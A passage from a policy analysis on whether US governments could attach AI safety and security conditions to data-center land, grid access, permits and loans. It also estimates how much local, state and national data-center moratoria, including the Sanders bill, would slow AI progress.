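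Governor Greg Abbott went further on August 3, 2026, directing regulators to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any could move forward (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). One of his reasons was that some data centers had failed to answer a state survey about their water and power use. The same day, ERCOT paused its first joint study of large connection requests and stopped approving the start-up of data centers of 75 megawatts or more. In September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until the audit was complete.

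Companies answered ERCOT's questionnaire once their grid connections were at stake. By November 5, ERCOT had received responses from 93% of 465 projects, according to Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. This is good evidence that control over the grid can make developers disclose information. It's much weaker evidence that they would accept a restriction such as delaying a new AI model, which is a much greater burden than filling in a questionnaire.

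The permit pause was harder to enforce. Two campaign groups, Public Citizen and FracTracker Alliance, found that the environmental agency was still approving some data-center permits after Abbott's letter. The agency then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system. It resumed normal reviews on November 16, more than three weeks before the audit reports were due. National Law Review found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had lifted its pause, so a developer could get a permit to build but not a grid connection.

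Abbott lost re-election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt data-center projects until lawmakers passed stricter rules. Conditions that depend on a governor's letter can change quickly.

### The legal basis for a safety condition

The federal government has the clearest legal route to imposing safety conditions when it acts as a landlord or lender, because it can choose its tenants and negotiate the terms. Trump's order relies on existing laws that let the Energy, Interior and Defense departments make land available. A future president could use the same laws to bring back Biden's conditions without new legislation. A signed lease would normally outlast the order behind it, so Biden's order could have had a lasting effect if it had not ended before the leasing stage.

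Some current projects could still take on new obligations. Amentum had only been invited to negotiate a lease at Savannah River, and the final lease also depends on permits and on safety and security reviews. The Energy Department could ask for an agreement with CAISI during those negotiations if the administration wanted one.

Electricity regulators have much less freedom. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked FERC to write rules for connecting customers above 20 megawatts to the interstate transmission grid. He proposed faster studies for those that agree to reduce their use when the grid is short of power. FERC acts mainly under the Federal Power Act, which requires terms of service to be just and reasonable and forbids undue discrimination between customers. There is a good reason to connect a data center sooner if it can switch off at peak times, because it needs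 less from the grid. Model safety doesn't provide a similar reason, because a data center running a dangerous model affects the grid in the same way as one with equal demand running a well-tested model.

Texas officials face a similar limit. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers* lists changes that the state's utility commission and ERCOT want from lawmakers, including clearer authority to set extra reliability requirements for data centers. If they think they need a clearer law to set reliability requirements, they would almost certainly need one to require tests of AI models.

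Two of their other requests are closer to safety rules. One would make data centers register with the state, and lawmakers could require the register to list the AI developers using each site. Another would extend a law on critical infrastructure to large data centers, to stop foreign actors from using them to threaten the grid. Access would then depend on who controls a data center as well as how much power it draws.

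Regulators could probably justify some cybersecurity rules on the grounds of grid reliability, which is already their concern. An intruder who could switch a gigawatt of computers on and off might destabilise the grid, so regulators have a reason to ask who can control them. But this reasoning covers only part of AI security, because a thief could copy a model's weights without changing the site's electricity use.

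Utility regulators also lack the expertise to judge a model. Lawmakers could have CAISI or an approved auditor evaluate it, so that the utility only had to check for a certificate. Texas has set a similar precedent by telling environmental officials to hold permits until the grid operator finished its audit. The evaluator would still need clear standards and enough staff, or its backlog would cause further delays.

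### Proposals to trade power for other duties

*Power Access for AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes that data centers get a faster or larger grid connection if they sign a binding plan to cut their demand at peak hours and in emergencies. This exchange requires no judgement about AI models. The paper's author, Arushi Sharma Frank, is a CSIS associate and also advises Emerald AI, one of the companies testing flexible data centers.

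Utilities would publish the standards in advance so developers could design their sites to meet them. A data center could comply by delaying some computing or by using its own batteries and generators. Sensors would show the grid operator whether it had reduced its demand as promised. Frank argues that this verification has been the missing element, because grid planners won't rely on flexibility they can't check.

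The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, connects power more directly to security. Its series *Compute in America* argues that the United States will need five-gigawatt clusters within about five years and that power is the main technological barrier to building them. IFP also warns that the investment will be worth little if foreign governments can steal the models. Companies that spend heavily on security put themselves at a short-term disadvantage, so IFP thinks the government will have to help.

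Together these two problems make a case for giving companies quick access to power in exchange for strong security. If only one company pays for strong security, its rivals can spend the same money on chips. But if every company that wants quick access to power has to meet the same standard, none of them falls behind the others by complying.

A safety version could combine Frank's method with the duties in Biden's order. For example, a developer might get an earlier connection if it met a stated security standard, let CAISI test its models before release and paid for independent audits. To close the gaps in Biden's order, the agreement would have to bind tenants as well as landlords and cover all of a developer's most capable models, wherever it trained them. It would also have to specify what the developer must do if a model failed a test.

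Breaches of a safety condition would be harder to prove than breaches under Frank's proposal. A meter can show within minutes that a data center hasn't cut its demand, but testers can disagree for weeks about whether a model is dangerous. Cutting the power during such a dispute would interrupt service for customers who had done nothing wrong. Withholding the next stage of a grid connection might be a better penalty, since large campuses grow one building at a time.

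### How much an earlier connection is worth

A company would accept such an agreement only if it gained more than it gave up. If a one-gigawatt site brings in $20 billion in revenue a year and costs $8.5 billion a year, each month of earlier operation is worth about $1 billion. A government that could open the site six months sooner could therefore ask for security and testing that cost the company nearly $6 billion.

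The offer loses most of this value if the company can get power just as quickly on its own, usually by generating it from gas on site. Crusoe's gas plant at Abilene took 13 months, while Paducah is about five years from completion. A developer that already has turbines has little reason to accept extra duties for a slower federal site. Developers who still have to order large turbines are less able to refuse them.

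Kern reports, for example, that in Texas in late 2026, Chevron's off-grid plant for Microsoft was among the projects going ahead while ERCOT's pause kept others waiting. SpaceX appears to have received the first data-center permit issued after the environmental agency resumed its reviews, for a $24 billion project at Starbase.

Developers can also move to places with fewer conditions, much as xAI put Colossus 2's turbines in Mississippi. If one state alone required safety tests, it might lose data centers and tax revenue while developers trained the same models elsewhere. A national rule would prevent this within the United States but make foreign sites more attractive. IFP pointed to a proposed five-gigawatt campus in Brazil and to Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in the Emirati company G42 as signs that developers were already looking abroad for power. The US government would keep some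 influence over such sites through chip export controls.

Safety conditions on grid access would also have less force than the number of connection requests suggests, because many of the requests are speculative. In September, ERCOT conditionally put 204 projects totaling 66.4 GW in its top category and left 373 projects totaling 302.2 GW out of its first joint study. Refusing power to a speculative project does little harm to its developer and doesn't improve safety.

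A condition on new connections also wouldn't cover existing data centers, and a developer could move its riskiest work to them. The condition would cover a growing share of AI computing as new sites opened, but in its first years it might miss the models that mattered most.

Governments can also ask only so much of developers in exchange for land and grid access. Each extra requirement in Biden's order, such as clean power or American chips, made federal sites less attractive. Officials now use much of their bargaining power to protect households from higher electricity bills, which many voters notice more than the security of model weights. A safety condition would have to compete with these demands unless the government offered developers more in return.

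### Why federal help could still matter

A developer that generates power on site doesn't have to rely on the utility, but it still needs government approval. Gas plants require air permits and sometimes pipelines across public land, as Project Jupiter's delays showed. An air regulator generally can't refuse a permit over concerns about an AI model, because its legal task is to limit pollution. But the government could offer extra staff and a coordinated review schedule to developers that accept safety duties, while others go through the ordinary process.

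Trump's order already lets a federal permitting council publish timetables for large data-center projects and move eligible ones into a faster process. A later order could make safety duties a condition of entering that process. This would work only if the ordinary process stayed noticeably slower, so permitting reforms that sped up every project would weaken developers' incentive to accept those duties.

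Federal loans could reach developers that don't want federal land. A loan contract can include security standards and audit rights, and a borrower that breaks it can lose later loan payouts. Loans would matter least to companies that can pay for their own data centers, which include some of the leading AI developers. But if investors became less willing to fund data centers later in the decade, even a rich developer might accept stricter terms for a cheaper loan.

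## Data-center moratoria as a way to slow AI

Many Americans would rather stop data centers than allow them with conditions. Hundreds of local governments have adopted moratoria, which are usually temporary bans on approving or building data centers. Most supporters want to keep their electricity bills down and protect their surroundings, but some people who worry about AI itself support the bans because a moratorium might slow AI down.

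### The movement in December 2026

Local opposition to data centers grew along with construction. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion by June, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Some of the rise may reflect more building and more news coverage.

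Nobody has a complete list of local moratoria. *Moratorium Nation*, an online inventory, has 222 entries in 30 states, mostly for moratoria of 6 to 12 months. The National League of Cities counted 76 local governments that had adopted or attempted a halt by August 2026, including three with permanent bans, according to Farmington Voice's *Dozens of U.S. Cities Enact Data Center Moratoriums and Bans* (2026). By October, SemiAnalysis had found more than 300 local moratoria.

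States have been more cautious. Lawmakers in at least 11 states had introduced moratorium bills by March 2026, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026), and several soon stalled. Maine's legislature passed one, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because, she said, it would block a project in the town of Jay that local people wanted (Bridges, *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States*, 2026).

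New York's legislature voted in June for a one-year halt on permits for data centers above 20 megawatts. Governor Kathy Hochul instead signed a narrower executive order on July 14, which Mondaq's *Using Temporary Pauses To Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026) calls the first statewide moratorium. Developers have challenged local halts in court, and Mondaq reports that several places have withdrawn or replaced theirs. Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a moratorium because of the threat of a lawsuit, after a state senator wrote that the county had no authority to impose one.

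On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose tighter limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Many of the measures cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, instead of banning data centers. *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, counts about 266,000 votes on local measures, 77% of them for restrictions.

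The elections for governor matter more than the local measures, which directly affect only 1.6 to 1.9 GW among projects of known size. Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* identifies nine states whose governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. These states hold 158.6 GW of planned capacity, more than half of it in Texas.

### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

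On March 25, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack.

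Under the bill, nobody could start or continue building such a site, or upgrade an existing one. Most state and local pauses exempt projects that already have approval, but the bill would stop construction already under way. Cleanview counts 56.7 GW under construction nationwide. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old chips with better ones would probably count. Existing sites could keep running, and the bill sets no limit on the models companies train there.

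The halt would last until Congress passed laws that did all of the following and expressly ended it:

- The federal government would have to approve AI products as safe before their release.
- Government policies would have to prevent AI from displacing workers and share the wealth it creates.
- New data centers could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would also need local consent and would have to create union jobs.

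The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, to stop developers from moving abroad. The Energy Secretary could inspect sites and would publish quarterly reports on their water and power use, noise and wages. The reports wouldn't have to cover the number of chips or what companies use them for.

AP's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. Democrats have since won control of both, and Slade and colleagues count at least 47 winning congressional candidates who backed a federal moratorium. President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would require a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

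### Different reasons for the same policy

Bridges and her team at the University of Virginia reviewed more than 700 data-center policies and found that fear of higher electricity bills was a dominant theme. Communities also worry about water and noise. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement against data centers to Black-led groups in Memphis, which fought pollution from xAI's site there.

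Sanders puts more weight on the dangers of AI itself. *Do the environmental costs of AI data centers justify construction moratoria?* notes that he did not mention environmental costs when he called for a halt in a December 2025 video. His bill begins with predictions of mass job losses and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

These differences affect when a halt would end. A data center that pays for its own power and uses little water would satisfy many opponents, even if it trained a dangerous model. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) finds that most of the winning Democratic candidates for governor promised to make data centers pay their grid costs rather than stop them.

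### The case for using moratoria against AI risk

*An open letter to EA and AI safety on decelerating AI* argues that slowing AI would be among the most effective and robust ways to reduce its risks, and asks why people who work on AI safety haven't made it a top priority. If nobody yet knows how to make superhuman AI safe, extra time is valuable even without a detailed plan for using it. According to GigaLaw's *Legislation Would Block New Data Centers Until AI Regulations Enacted*, Sanders wants to pause data-center construction to give Congress time to debate AI rules.

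A halt on construction also has public support, which might be hard to win for a more technical AI rule. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) cites an August survey in which 75% of respondents opposed data centers in their own communities. A halt would be fairly easy to enforce, since large building sites are hard to hide.

Some supporters hope a data-center ban would be the first of several. Once lawmakers accepted that they should restrain AI, they could extend the ban to whatever it missed.

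### Why local bans stop so little

Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports on a SemiAnalysis audit of the areas with moratoria, excluding the Texas permit pause. Only 2.3 GW of the about 21 GW of projects in those areas was likely to be delayed. SemiAnalysis expected 38 GW to open across the country in 2027. Most moratoria didn't apply to the project's site, began after the project had its permit, or would expire before the developer needed approval.

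Rystad Energy estimates that only 16% of the capacity it expects to be built still needs approval. DCNN's *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1* (2026) cites a figure from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that 68% of planned capacity has yet to pass permitting. Both can be right, because announced plans include many speculative projects that Rystad Energy doesn't expect anyone to build. Permit moratoria would therefore matter more after 2030, when today's approved projects are finished.

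The same distinction helps explain some large claims about opposition. Live in the Future, a blog, puts the capacity stranded by opposition at 38 GW. Rystad Energy expects developers to build about 40% of the capacity announced for 2027 to 2030. If that rate applied to the stranded projects, the real loss would be about 15 GW.

Developers also hurry when they expect a pause. Texas approved 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants within days of resuming permits in November. Cleanview's *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* forecasts 6 to 10 GW more before the new governor takes office.

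The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* argues for a national halt mainly because one town's ban can send a project to a neighboring district with weaker protections. The project may still raise bills in the town that rejected it if both places use the same utility.

### How long a moratorium would delay AI

Rystad Energy forecasts that about 3 GW of data-center capacity will open late if Texas brings back its pause in January and keeps it until September 2027. If the state pauses last another year, Rystad expects American data centers to have about 170 GW of capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, or 4% less.

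On the old time-horizon trend, the model by Whitfill and colleagues implies that losing 4% of compute would delay AI progress by about 11 days. If AI uses only half of all data-center capacity but bears the whole loss, it loses 8% of its compute, and the delay grows to about 23 days.

A national halt needs a different calculation because software keeps improving when compute stops growing. The estimates below use the growth law for software research. They assume that compute is the only research input and that software initially improves threefold a year. They compare a two-year halt beginning in January 2027 with compute growth of 2.1 to 3.1 times a year. The lower rate allows for a mild power shortage. Nobody has measured how much blocked capacity moves elsewhere, so the last column assumes half of it does.

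| Moratorium | Delay if nothing relocates | Delay if half relocates |
|---|---|---|
| Local bans (2.3 GW late) | 1 to 2 weeks | Under a week |
| New Texas pause until September 2027 (3 GW late) | 1 to 2 weeks | About a week or less |
| State pauses extended by a year (7 GW missing at the end of 2029) | 2 to 3 weeks | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Every expected project without approval blocked until 2030 (19 GW) | 1 to 2 months | 2 to 4 weeks |
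| Two-year national halt, owners can replace chips | 9 to 13 months | About 4 months |
| Two-year national halt, no upgrades | 16 to 18 months | 5 to 6 months |

The first three delays would mostly be temporary, since Rystad Energy expects most of the late capacity to be running by the end of 2030. Rystad also finds that slow construction already delays nearly a third of the capacity expected in 2027 and 2028, far more than the pauses do.

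A national halt has a much larger effect because it stops projects that already have approval and leaves developers no other state to move to. Its effect grows with time. In the AI Futures Model, a permanent freeze from 2027 delays automated coding by nine years. All these delays would be shorter if AI researchers could keep speeding up software progress without more chips.

### Moving abroad

Critics argue that compute would move elsewhere, and they are largely right about local bans. Whether they are right about a national halt depends on the export ban, because American developers already rent sites abroad and, without a ban, could send new chips there. The last column of the table shows how much this would weaken the halt.

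In principle, the export ban addresses this objection. Enforcing it would be difficult, since smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips into China despite narrower controls. China would also keep building with its own chips. Without agreements with other governments, a lasting American halt would therefore shrink the American lead.

### Which developers would lose most

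Leading developers already have working data centers, and a halt on new construction makes them more valuable. National Law Review reports early signs of this after the November votes, and notes that existing sites would face less new competition and might charge higher rents. New state rules could have a similar effect. Virginia will require some large customers to provide collateral of up to $1.5 million per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a one-gigawatt site, about 4% of the construction cost. Microsoft can provide that more easily than a startup can.

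Leading developers can also expand when total compute is fixed by taking compute from other users. If a leading developer doubled its share during a two-year national halt, it would be delayed by 1 to 7 months instead of 9 to 13. If the halt also banned upgrades, doubling its share would cut the delay from 16–18 months to about 9–13. A halt might therefore slow smaller companies and ordinary customers much more than the developers its supporters worry about most.

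State pauses could still hurt a leading AI company if its projects are in the states that adopt them. According to Cleanview, all of OpenAI's planned data centers are in states where the new governor backed a pause during the campaign. OpenAI can rent elsewhere, but at a higher price. Supporters of pauses can also argue that delaying frontier AI by a few months is better than not delaying it at all.

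### A jump when the halt ends

Chipmakers could keep producing during a data-center moratorium, and developers might store the chips until they could use them. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* lists this problem, known as a compute overhang, among the foreseeable downsides of a brief pause. AI capabilities might then rise suddenly when the restrictions ended, leaving less time to notice problems than steady growth would.

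The size of the jump depends on how much computing capacity developers can bring online. Two years of chip improvements would roughly double the compute at existing sites, and owners could install the new chips within months of an upgrade ban ending. They could also finish the data centers whose construction the halt had interrupted. American AI had roughly 40 GW of capacity at the end of 2026, and most of the 56.7 GW under construction might open within a year or so of work resuming. If all of it served AI, compute could rise more than fourfold in little over a year, compared with two- to threefold a year without a halt.

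Electricity might even be easier to get than before, because the bill stops data centers but not power plants, and the grid should gain more than 30 GW of firm supply over the two years.

Such a large jump would require an enormous number of chips. About 20 million AI chips were in data centers in July 2026, according to Epoch AI figures quoted in *Weekly* (2026), and the number was doubling roughly every nine months. Two more years at that pace would add over 100 million. Few companies would buy that many chips to store them while newer ones made them obsolete. With most American sales and many exports banned, chipmakers would probably cut production instead.

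Lawmakers could also reduce the risk by letting sites reopen in stages. Once the halt ended, the Sanders bill would require federal approval of AI products before release. That would help limit the risk from public launches, but it wouldn't restrict what a company trained or used internally, where a sudden increase in compute might be most dangerous.

A halt might never end if the conditions for lifting it are hard to meet. *Resolved*, a collection of debate arguments, points out that eight states still restrict new nuclear plants. California's ban stays in place until there is a federal solution for nuclear waste, which has been missing for decades. A requirement that AI not displace workers could be just as hard to meet. People who think superhuman AI can't yet be made safe may welcome a halt that lasts that long, while those who expect great benefits from AI would consider it a serious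 loss.

### Stopping construction or pausing training

The Sanders bill quotes *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, a March 2023 open letter that asked developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Such a pause would directly and immediately stop the training of the most capable new models. A construction halt would leave every working chip available, so developers could still build much stronger models while it lasted. It would slow them only gradually, as they missed out on new compute.

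A training pause is harder to enforce than a data-center moratorium, because inspectors would have to know what companies were doing with their chips. The two policies could support each other, because inspectors would have fewer places to watch if fewer new data centers were built.

Some people want AI development stopped for much longer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide halt on developing and deploying frontier AI, possibly for decades, after governments have built the means to monitor and restrict it. *Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes that kind of long-term ban, which would need unprecedented international cooperation, from slowing AI, which governments can do without everyone's agreement. An American data-center moratorium could slow AI, but it couldn't permanently prevent a dangerous system from being built.

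### Allies and political cost

In *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a writer who shares many of Sanders's concerns doubts that a temporary halt would slow AI much. The writer worries more that if the public connects AI safety with weak environmental arguments and left-wing populism, opponents may find it easier to defeat more important rules. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues from the left that blocking data centers is a tempting shortcut that doesn't give the public control over how AI develops.

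The concern about a partisan label looks weaker after 2026. Texas's pause came from a Republican governor, and a year earlier Data Center Watch had found Republican-leaning states such as Georgia and Indiana leading the opposition. The disagreement is still mostly about strategy. People who accept the same estimate of the delay could still disagree about whether it was worth the political effort, or whether a popular but poorly targeted law would lead to better ones.

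State legislatures will provide some evidence in 2027, when they negotiate the rules that would end the new governors' pauses. If they settle for higher grid charges and cleaner power, developers will pay more to build but won't have to test their models more carefully.
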